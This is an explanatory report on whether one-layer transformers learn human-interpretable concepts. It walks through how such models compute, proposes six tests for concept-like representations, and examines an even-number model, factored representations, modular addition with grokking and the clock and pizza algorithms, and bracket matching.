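# Whether one-layer transformers trained on small corpora learn human-interpretable concepts

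## What the question means and how a small transformer works

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the predictions fit a body of text, the corpus. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into those weights. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) give the example "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for". They argue that finishing this sentence sensibly requires knowing that hungry people look for food. A trained model may have an internal state that corresponds to hunger, or its weights may hold only a record of which words tend to follow which, and that record may be enough to produce "a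 snack".

Very small transformers suit this question because a researcher can inspect every weight. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies models with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. The paper concludes that nothing about the algorithm in its simplest one-layer models remains unexplained. However, it compares understanding these models to understanding a large database, where a person can look up any entry but can't keep all of them in mind.

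### One sentence through one layer

For example, a one-layer model given the words "The dog chased the" must predict the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps involved and gives their equations.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers set for that token during training. Many models add a second list that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors, one at each of the four positions, are the start of the residual stream. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it.

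Next come the attention heads, which move information between positions. At the final "the", a head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to that point. The match between query and key gives a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head might put 0.6 on "chased", 0.3 on "dog" and the rest on the two articles. It then adds up a transformed copy of each token's vector in those proportions and writes the sum into the stream at the final "the". With x for the vectors in the stream and d for the size of the head:

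weight of position j, seen from i = softmax of (xᵢ · QK · xⱼ) / √d

output at i = sum over j of weight × (xⱼ · OV)

The QK matrix, or QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines how attending to them affects the prediction.

The MLP, a block of neurons, comes next and processes each position separately. One matrix feeds the neurons, a non-linear function (often one that sets negative values to zero) acts on each of them, and a second matrix carries the result back to the stream. A neuron can still respond to the combination of "chased" and "dog", because the vector at the final "the" already contains some information from both words.

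Finally an unembedding matrix converts the last vector into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since each component only added to the stream, each logit is a sum of separate contributions. (Real models also rescale the stream at several points, which complicates the sum.) With invented numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Contribution | cat | ball | ran |
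|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "the" | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Attention head | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Softmax gives "cat" 73%, "ball" 27% and "ran" under 1%. Without the head's row, "cat" and "ball" tie at 49% each, so the head's row puts "cat" ahead. Researchers call this removal ablation. In a real model, ablating the head would also change the MLP's row, because the MLP's input includes the head's output.

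### Leaving out the MLP, adding a second layer

Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with attention-only models, which have attention heads but no MLP, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs. They called this omission a major weakness. Without an MLP, the logits of a one-layer model are a linear function of the tokens once the attention weights are fixed. Each attended token adds its own amount to each logit, and no later step adds an amount that depends on two tokens occurring together.

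A second layer adds composition. In a one-layer model, the key for "dog" depends only on that token and its position. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can record the preceding token in the residual stream at "dog", and a second-layer head can then find tokens by what came before them.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be much larger than a two-layer one to do a simple task on long inputs. The task is to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. After "red ball, blue cup, red", the answer is "ball". The paper measures a model's size as the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of numerical precision. With one layer, this product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers can do the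 task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The proof treats a head's output as a compressed message about the earlier tokens. If a small one-layer model could solve the task, one person could use it to send another a long string of bits in a message shorter than the string, which is impossible. The bound holds whatever computation follows the attention step, so adding an MLP doesn't remove it. A one-layer model could still succeed on short inputs.

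### Token, class, abstract category

Suppose a researcher finds a state in a model that is active at the word "hungry". It could be tracking any of three things.

At the lowest level, the state tracks a particular token, such as "hungry", and would ignore "starving". One level up, it tracks a class of tokens or contexts. It might be active on "hungry", "thirsty", "tired" and "sleepy", which appear in the same places in children's stories, such as after "was very". Appearing in similar contexts is enough for tokens to form such a class, and the class need not match any idea a person has. At the highest level, the state tracks an abstract category regardless of wording. It is active for "hungry", "her tummy rumbled" and "he had eaten nothing since breakfast". A plausible example comes from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates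 on Coffins*, quote its developers' report of features that respond to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text.

The literature uses "concept" for all three levels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys work in which the word covers anything from words that begin with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. A claim that a model has learned a concept therefore means little unless we know the level. Ordinary predictions do not reveal the level, since a state at any of the three could lead the model to predict food after "Jack was hungry".

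### Six tests

Six tests help to place a state that someone has proposed as the model's representation of hunger.

| Test | The state passes if | It fails if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | it is active only when someone in the text is hungry | it is also active on "Hungary" |
| Sensitivity | it is active whenever someone in the text is hungry | it misses half of the hungry characters |
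| Effect | raising it makes "eat" and "food" more likely, and removing it makes them less likely | removing it changes no prediction |
| Independence from tokens | it responds to "starving" and to a rumbling tummy | it responds only to "hungry" |
| Extension | it responds to a hungry dragon when the corpus had only hungry children | it works only for phrases from the corpus |
| Combination | in "Tom was not hungry but the dog was", it leads the model to expect the dog to eat | the model expects Tom to eat |

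The first two tests should be applied together, because a state that is active on every token has perfect sensitivity but is useless for detecting a concept. If hunger occurs in 1% of passages and a state is active in 2%, including all those where hunger occurs, the state has perfect sensitivity but is wrong half the time it is active. (Interpretability researchers use "specificity" for the share of a state's activations in which the concept is present, which statisticians call precision.) *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied these two tests and the test of effect to a one-layer model.

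The test of effect is needed because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a successful probe does not show that the model relies on the property when it predicts. Testing that requires changing the state and observing the output. Ronge and colleagues therefore start from a definition with two parts. The state must activate on instances of the concept, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the prediction. When they tried such manipulations on Llama 3.1, an open model, the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the manipulation and the context, so one striking demonstration is weak evidence for a general effect.

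Probes are also a problem for the fourth test, because a probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label. Wang and colleagues use the usual remedy, a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains a second probe on those labels and subtracts its score from the first probe's. If a probe for hunger reaches 90% and the control reaches 80%, only the ten-point difference reflects anything beyond word identity.

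The best evidence so far for extension comes from bigger models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes directions for 1,036 concepts, each computed as the average activation over stories about the concept minus the average over stories about its opposite. It reports that these directions also picked out their concepts in chat dialogues and web text, across six models. A one-layer model trained only on children's stories can't be usefully tested on such varied text, so the new cases have to be unfamiliar characters, phrasings or combinations.

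A single layer of attention has a known weakness in combining information. Elhage and colleagues found that if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it can't match each preposition to the right noun. How much this kind of failure should count is debatable. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats composition as a symptom of representation, not a requirement for it, and on that view a state that combines badly may still represent something.

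A concept-like representation is an internal state that passes these tests to a stated degree. The last three tests provide most of the evidence for any representation above the token level, because a detector for a single token can pass the first three. For example, a detector for the token "hungry" passes them in a corpus where every hungry character is described as "hungry" and never as "starving".

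### Interpretable is not the same as human-like

A state is interpretable if a person can describe it and predict when it will be active. It resembles one of the person's concepts if it groups cases and supports conclusions as that concept does. For example, a state that is active on the second token after every opening quotation mark is interpretable, but it doesn't resemble any concept people think with.

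Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured capability and interpretability separately in six image models. They showed 377 people what a feature responded to, then asked some to click where it would be active in a new image and others to describe it in words. Interpretable features were more common in models whose broad categories matched human judgments of similarity, but a match in fine detail made no such difference. People also judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model that came last both on the clicking task and on how well people's descriptions agreed. Text models may differ, but these results are a reason to distrust the feeling that a list of example sentences obviously shows a concept.

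*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Under this definition, every feature is interpretable, which can hide the difference between what a model represents and what people can interpret. It is safer to use the word only for a direction in a model's activations that someone proposes as a meaningful unit, and then test whether it is one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further. They start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, so people will need new words for the machines' concepts.

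Philosophers also draw a more basic distinction, between carrying information about something and representing it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody supposes that the tree represents its age. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a system's state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman argues that large language models sometimes meet all four conditions, but deliberately leaves open whether those states are concepts. What a human concept consists of is also disputed.

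### How small is a small corpus?

The smallest corpora in this literature are artificial. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer model on 2,000 sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, at most 100,000 tokens in total, with a vocabulary of twelve.

TinyStories, the children's-story corpus that Eldan and Li built, is far larger. They had bigger language models write simple stories around words picked at random from a list of about 1,500. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) gives the size as 2 million stories, and *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) gives a measured average of 175 words per story, for a total of roughly 350 million words. The text is repetitive; Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about as many stories,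 with an average of 225 words.

Corpus size can also be compared with the amount of language a child takes in. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the BabyLM challenge, a research competition, limits entrants to fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. The upper limit is roughly the amount of language an English-speaking child takes in by about the age of twelve (*Filling in the Mechanisms*, 2026). TinyStories has more than three times that many words, though in a much narrower range. Bazin and colleagues add that most of the models they reviewed went through their corpus three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once.

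A small model can be trained on a large corpus. The best-known study of a one-layer transformer, by Bricken and colleagues, used a model trained on 100 billion tokens of general text, nearly three hundred times the number of words in TinyStories. Its results are good evidence about what one layer can represent, but much weaker evidence about what a model can learn from a small corpus.

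## A two-dimensional model that separates even numbers from odd ones

Mahajne and Moldwin gave their one-layer transformer a simple rule: after a plus sign, output the most recent even number. The sequences consist of the numbers 0 to 10 and the plus sign. For example, "5 3 8 7 +" continues with 8. Everywhere except after a plus sign, the next token has a 30% chance of being a plus sign, and the eleven numbers share the remaining 70% equally.

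The model has one attention head, an MLP of 32 neurons, and a context window of eight tokens. Each vector in its residual stream contains only two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane without losing information. Vectors in ordinary language models contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers have to compress them before plotting them, which can lose or distort structure.

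### From tokens to a prediction

Mahajne and Moldwin follow the sequence "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +" through the trained model. The correct next token is 6.

The model first maps each token to a point in the plane. After training, the six even numbers are spaced out at the top, the five odd numbers are bunched near the centre and the plus sign is far from both groups. The model then adds one of eight position vectors to each token vector. These position vectors run from bottom to top in order from the earliest position to the latest. Their range is small compared with the spread of the tokens, so adding one shifts a token slightly without moving it into another group.

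Next, the head compares the query at the final plus sign with the key at every position up to that point. Since each key comes from a token vector x plus a position vector p, the score splits into two parts (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

score of position j = q · (K xⱼ) + q · (K pⱼ)

Here q is the query and K is the matrix that produces keys. The first part depends on which token is at position j and the second on how late it comes. In the trained model, even numbers score higher than odd ones, and later positions score higher than earlier ones. With invented numbers, and positions counted from 0:

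| Token | Position | Token part | Position part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 6 | 4 | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Softmax turns these scores into a weight of 98% on the 6. The method works only if the advantage of even numbers outweighs the position part, or the more recent 5 would outscore the 6. The even numbers also have to score about equally apart from position, or an earlier 4 could outscore a later 6. In the real model, the head's output at the plus sign is nearly a copy of the 6's value vector, which is what the 6 contributes when the head attends to it.

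The prediction depends on where the resulting point lies in the plane, which the MLP and the output weights divide into regions by most likely next token. In the upper half no number stands out, and the plus sign is the best guess because it is the most common token. The lower half contains six zones, one for each even number. The plus sign's own vector already lies in the lower half, so even before attention the most likely next token is an even number, though not necessarily the right one. Adding the value vector of the 6 moves the point into the zone for 6. The earlier plus sign ends up in the zone for 4 in the same way.

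This account of the model is nearly complete, but it describes the MLP only as a map from points to predictions. Mahajne and Moldwin do not say what the 32 neurons do individually.

### Why the odd numbers bunch together

The layout suits the task. The model has to reproduce each of the six even numbers, and two tokens with the same vector would produce the same output, so the even numbers need different vectors. An odd number is never the answer after a plus sign and only has to be ignored. Swapping every 3 with every 7 in the corpus would leave its statistics unchanged, and telling the two apart would not improve any prediction. Odd numbers still occur as next tokens elsewhere, but the model predicts them with output weights that are separate from the input vectors, so the input vectors can be close together without making those predictions worse.

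Mahajne and Moldwin measured how often the model's top guess after a plus sign was wrong during training, which shows when the model learned the rule. This error starts near 90%, about what random guessing among twelve tokens would give, stays roughly flat for 7,500 steps, and then falls to near zero before training ends at step 20,000. The general prediction loss falls steeply in the first 2,000 steps, while the model learns how common each token is and the plus sign moves away from the numbers. The split between even and odd settles between steps 5,000 and 10,000.

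The grouping can begin to form during the flat stretch, before the error falls much. A model that had learned only that the answer is even, and guessed among the six even numbers, would still be wrong five times out of six.

### The six tests

The candidate for a representation of "even" is the part of a number's key that produces a high attention score with a plus sign's query. It is specific and sensitive, since even numbers consistently score higher than odd ones. This is a modest result because the model has only eleven numbers to separate.

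Mahajne and Moldwin report no ablations, so the evidence for an effect comes from following the calculation, which is strong evidence in a model this small. If a researcher gave the 7 the vector of the 6, the model would have to treat it as a 6, because later components receive no other information about the token. But that edit changes the number's whole identity, so a better test of evenness would move the 7's vector just far enough to get the high score and then check whether the plus sign attends to it.

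Independence from tokens is impossible to test here because the corpus has only one written form for each number. It contains "6", for example, but not "six" or "half a dozen".

Unlike a person who knows what "even" means, the model cannot extend the concept to a number missing from its training corpus. Each token has its own freely learned vector, so the vector for 8 does not help to place one for 12. If the vocabulary had included 12 but the corpus had not, the input vector for 12 would have stayed at its random starting point, apart from shrinking by about 18% under the training settings. Even if that point happened to lie among the even numbers, nothing in training would have led the output side to form a zone for 12.

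Any number directly after a plus sign must be even, so a sequence could show that 12 is even by placing it there. A one-layer model can't use this clue to score the 12, because its keys contain no information about the preceding token.

Experiments on larger models suggest that the difficulty with unseen tokens is general. In *To See the Unseen* (2026), Lazić, Fowl and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" They kept 100 tokens in the vocabulary but out of the training data, then used them as symbols in test problems. Standard models failed when even one symbol was new. The models had learned never to output the unused tokens, and training had pushed those tokens' vectors so close together that the models could hardly tell them apart. Freezing all the token vectors at their random starting values prevented this and allowed the models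 to handle new symbols. An earlier paper, *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023), had proved that an MLP without attention can't learn to distinguish unseen symbols, however long it trains.

These logic problems are easier than the even-number task because each problem contains all the information the model needs about a new symbol. Freezing the vectors would not help a model determine whether 12 is even.

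The evidence that the model can combine concepts is mixed. It combines "even" with "most recent", but only by adding two scores in one fixed way. Nobody has tested whether the same grouping could be used for another rule, such as finding the second most recent even number.

The plus-last-even model therefore reaches the middle of the three levels, a class of tokens, but shows no sign of an abstract category. Mahajne and Moldwin trained only one such model, from a single seed, and say that a more robust analysis would compare several. The argument from the task gives some reason to expect the same grouping in other runs, but not the same arrangement on the plane.

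### A category that the task supplied

Evenness was also built into the training data. Mahajne and Moldwin wrote a rule that treats 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 alike, and the model learned to do the same. The model receives only arbitrary labels, with no information that 8 is larger than 6 or that 6 is twice 3. If the rule had picked out 0, 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 instead, the training problem would have been identical apart from the names of the tokens, and a successful model would have grouped those six. We call the group "even" because we recognise it. The experiment shows that a one-layer transformer can find a class that its task requires, which is a weaker result than discovering a human concept. The same caution applies to other artificial tasks, including modular addition.

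For comparison, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for evenness in models whose task had no such rule. They trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 10 billion tokens of general text, then fitted a linear probe to its vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. On numbers not used to fit it, the probe separated even from odd with a score of 96, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they trained a model on the same text with every number replaced by a random one, drawn at the usual frequencies, the score fell to chance. The information about evenness therefore came from how numbers occur with words and with each other.

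Fu and colleagues also found a misleading pattern in the number vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of network. The vectors had a clear repeating pattern with a period of two, but a linear probe could not separate even numbers from odd ones in them. The same pattern appears in a count of how often each number occurs in the corpus. The transformer's result is better evidence of a learned category than the two-dimensional plot, but it comes from a much larger model and corpus, and it rests on a probe, which does not test whether the model uses the category.

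### Parts that no token reveals

An artificial task can be a harder test if its categories are not just groups named in the rule. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses data generated by five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process emits a symbol. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and two have four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and each combination becomes one token. A simpler version would have two processes that each emit 0 or 1, with the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 written as A, B, C and D. A model that receives only the letters has no direct indication that two processes produced them.

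To predict well, the model has to estimate the current state of each process from the tokens so far. Each process has three possible states, so each estimate takes two numbers, because two of the probabilities determine the third. A model could track all the combinations of states jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or keep five separate estimates, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes are independent, the separate estimates lose no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Shai and colleagues predicted that transformers would learn this factored form, with each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

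The prediction held approximately. Before training, capturing 95% of the variation in the model's activations took about 100 dimensions. After training it took 11, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. The subspaces overlapped a little. Their sizes added up to 14 dimensions, but together they filled 12. A wider model with more than enough dimensions for the joint form still learned the factored form.

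Shai and colleagues then made the factored form inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. A replaced token carries no information about any of the five processes, and the model can't reliably identify the replacements. Its uncertainty about each process therefore becomes linked to its uncertainty about the others, and five separate estimates no longer capture everything useful. At every noise level up to 50%, the models still compressed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

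Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward dividing the world into parts. The early compression supports this, but it may instead occur because models learn the patterns that reduce error most before they learn subtler ones. Two older kinds of network also ended up closer to the factored form than to the joint one, so the bias is not unique to transformers.

The main limitation for a report on one-layer models is that the published results come mostly from four-layer models, although Shai and colleagues also tried one to three layers. One finding still concerns the token vectors, which every transformer has. After training, these vectors already sort the 432 tokens by their hidden symbols before any attention takes place. The corpus was also not small, since a single training step used 25,000 sequences of eight tokens, twice as many tokens as Mahajne and Moldwin's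 whole corpus could contain.

The researchers put the five processes into the data, so this study also can't show that models find parts where nobody placed them. It is still stronger evidence than the even-number model, because the network did not use a workable alternative that was available. The estimates are also less tied to particular tokens, since different sequences that support the same predictions about a process should lead to the same estimate.

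Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, added the missing test of whether a model's internal estimates affect its predictions, again with four-layer models. Using data from two simulated agents that respond to each other, they replaced the model's estimate for one agent with an estimate from another sequence and left the other agent's estimate alone. The prediction moved about 98% of the way to the ideal prediction for that combination of estimates.

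The edit was much less reliable when they used a different process for one of the agents, and in one case it moved the prediction away from the target. They do not know why. They also found that in one setup a linear probe could recover at least 83% of the variation in both agents' estimates before the network was trained. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that training created a representation. The fall from 100 dimensions to 11 in Shai and colleagues' models is better evidence, because the untrained network did not have that structure.

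## How small models do modular addition and match brackets

The plus-last-even model copies a number from its input. In modular addition, the answer is usually not in the input, so a model has to compute it. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Each input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the model predicts the sum at the equals sign. The model has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. By the end of training, it answered nearly all the test pairs correctly.

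### Adding angles

Each hour on a clock covers 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The transformer represents an angle by its cosine and sine, two numbers that give a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then produce the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

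sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 10 the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87. For 3 they are 0 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point for 1 o'clock.

The model then turns this point into logits by computing cos(A + B − C) for each candidate answer with angle C. This value is largest when C matches A + B. Here the correct answer, 1, scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

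With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost a tie. The trained model avoids this by using five circles, on which the numbers come in different orders. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The model's frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the score that each circle gives to the right answer and to three wrong ones:

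| Candidate is too high by | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14, eight steps cover almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is too high by 8 scores nearly as well as the right one. Frequency 35 puts the same answer on the opposite side of its circle. If the five circles had equal weight, no wrong answer would total more than 2.6. (In the real model the weights differ somewhat.)

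The identities require the model to multiply a quantity that depends on one number by a quantity that depends on the other, and attention offers one way to do this. At the equals sign, a head divides its attention between the two numbers, and the share for the first number depends on both. The head then multiplies that share by a vector that depends on the first number alone. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads compute products of this kind, while the other two mainly strengthen the signal from the input vectors.

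### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the model's weights. The vectors for the 113 numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the model use five of them. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits.

Ablation confirmed that the model depends on these waves, and it is better evidence of this than a successful probe. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss, the measure of prediction error, by a large factor. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. The neurons influence the logits through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that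 guessing evenly among 113 answers would give.

Four more training runs with different seeds produced the same algorithm, each with a different combination of three or four frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why the frequencies vary in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They studied simpler networks, with 512 neurons, no attention and a modulus of 23. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the frequency with the largest initial share and the best initial alignment between input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others. Each neuron therefore ends up with one frequency, which depends on the random initial weights. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the errors cancel across many neurons whose waves are shifted by different amounts.

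Models trained outside Nanda and colleagues' setup also use a few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that in a transformer trained with a modulus of 97, five frequencies hold 98.5% of the energy in the number vectors. The share was about 75% in networks without attention. This comparison used one seed.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Nanda and colleagues' modular addition model had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), but its accuracy on the test pairs was still low. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

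To find out when the algorithm formed, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies used by the final model from the logits at many points during training. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them increasingly worsened predictions on the training pairs. The model was gradually replacing memorised answers with trigonometry, although its accuracy barely changed. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised part shrank and the test error fell suddenly.

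The switch from stored answers to a general rule depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Storing thousands of separate answers requires larger weights than one general rule, so weight decay favours the rule once it works. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, test error fell along with training error instead of later.

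Later work broadly agrees with this explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises research describing grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. That theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a model that generalises returns to memorising when trained further on too little data. He, Wang and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, into one memorising stage and two generalising stages, but they also explain it by the trade-off between reducing error and shrinking weights.

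Grokking shows that a model can perform equally well on its training data at two points in training while computing its answers differently. The models at epochs 1,400 and 14,000 both answer the training pairs correctly, but only the later model does modular addition. Results on the test pairs show this difference and are also evidence of extension, one of the six tests for a concept-like representation. The model extends to new pairs but not to new numbers, since each number occurs about 68 times in the training pairs.

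The model's representation of the sum is also less tied to particular tokens than the even-number grouping was. Each answer comes from 113 pairs, all with the same summed angle, so the model is grouping pairs by a relation between their members rather than just grouping individual tokens. But the task supplied this category, as it did with evenness.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and reported that similar networks can use a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention. The other had all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so the attention step could only add the vectors for the two numbers together.

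The networks with fixed attention also place the numbers on circles, but then use the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the answer, 1 o'clock. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the area nearest to it forms a pair of opposite slices, which is why the method is called pizza. A network can identify the slices using only absolute values, which its neurons can compute easily.

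The pizza has a weakness that makes it detectable. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. For pairs that are nearly opposite, the midpoint is so close to the centre that the answer is weak. In formulas, with w for the angle of one step on the circle:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

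The additional factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. To look for this factor, Zhong and colleagues reduced a fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the ordinary-attention network, the score for the right answer depended much less on the distance between the two numbers.

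The researchers then tested attention strengths between those of the two designs. As attention grew stronger, the networks changed fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like. These results cover only networks whose number vectors form clean circles, which just 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect test accuracy had. In others the vectors formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

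### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) examined the input to each neuron's non-linear function. In one-layer networks of both designs, this input was usually the sum of a wave in the first number and a wave in the second. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons with products of waves, but they measured the neurons' output, and a non-linear function can create products from a sum. The newer result suggests that the neurons do most of the multiplying, and that attention does much less of it than the original account implied.

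McCracken and colleagues compare the common algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both. In the networks, each frequency gives higher scores to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group. The groups are approximate, so the method also works for a prime modulus such as 113. The researchers predicted that the number of frequencies needed would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed that pattern.

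Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each design and reanalysed models published by Zhong and colleagues. In the published clock model, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a filled disc, as in the pizza model, whereas a pure clock would produce only the rim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

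This is good evidence that the two designs have much more in common than their names suggest, but it doesn't make them identical. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks do receive the products that the clock requires. The two designs also still differ strongly on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two number vectors. In addition, the mathematical argument assumes neurons that receive simple sums of waves, so it does not directly explain the networks without clean circles. (Some of those may still use waves, since a mixture of frequencies would fail the test for a circle.)

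Later work has confirmed the circles, the small set of frequencies and the cosine pattern in the logits. Researchers have not settled whether the remaining differences are large enough to distinguish two algorithms or only two versions of one. The answer depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

### Matching brackets without a visible stack

Bracket matching has a well-known textbook solution. A program places each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The bracket on top of the stack determines which closing bracket can come next. After "( [ ]", for example, only the round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be ")". A transformer could do something similar by attending to the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had observed attention patterns of this kind.

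Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested whether stack-like attention patterns are typical. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack.

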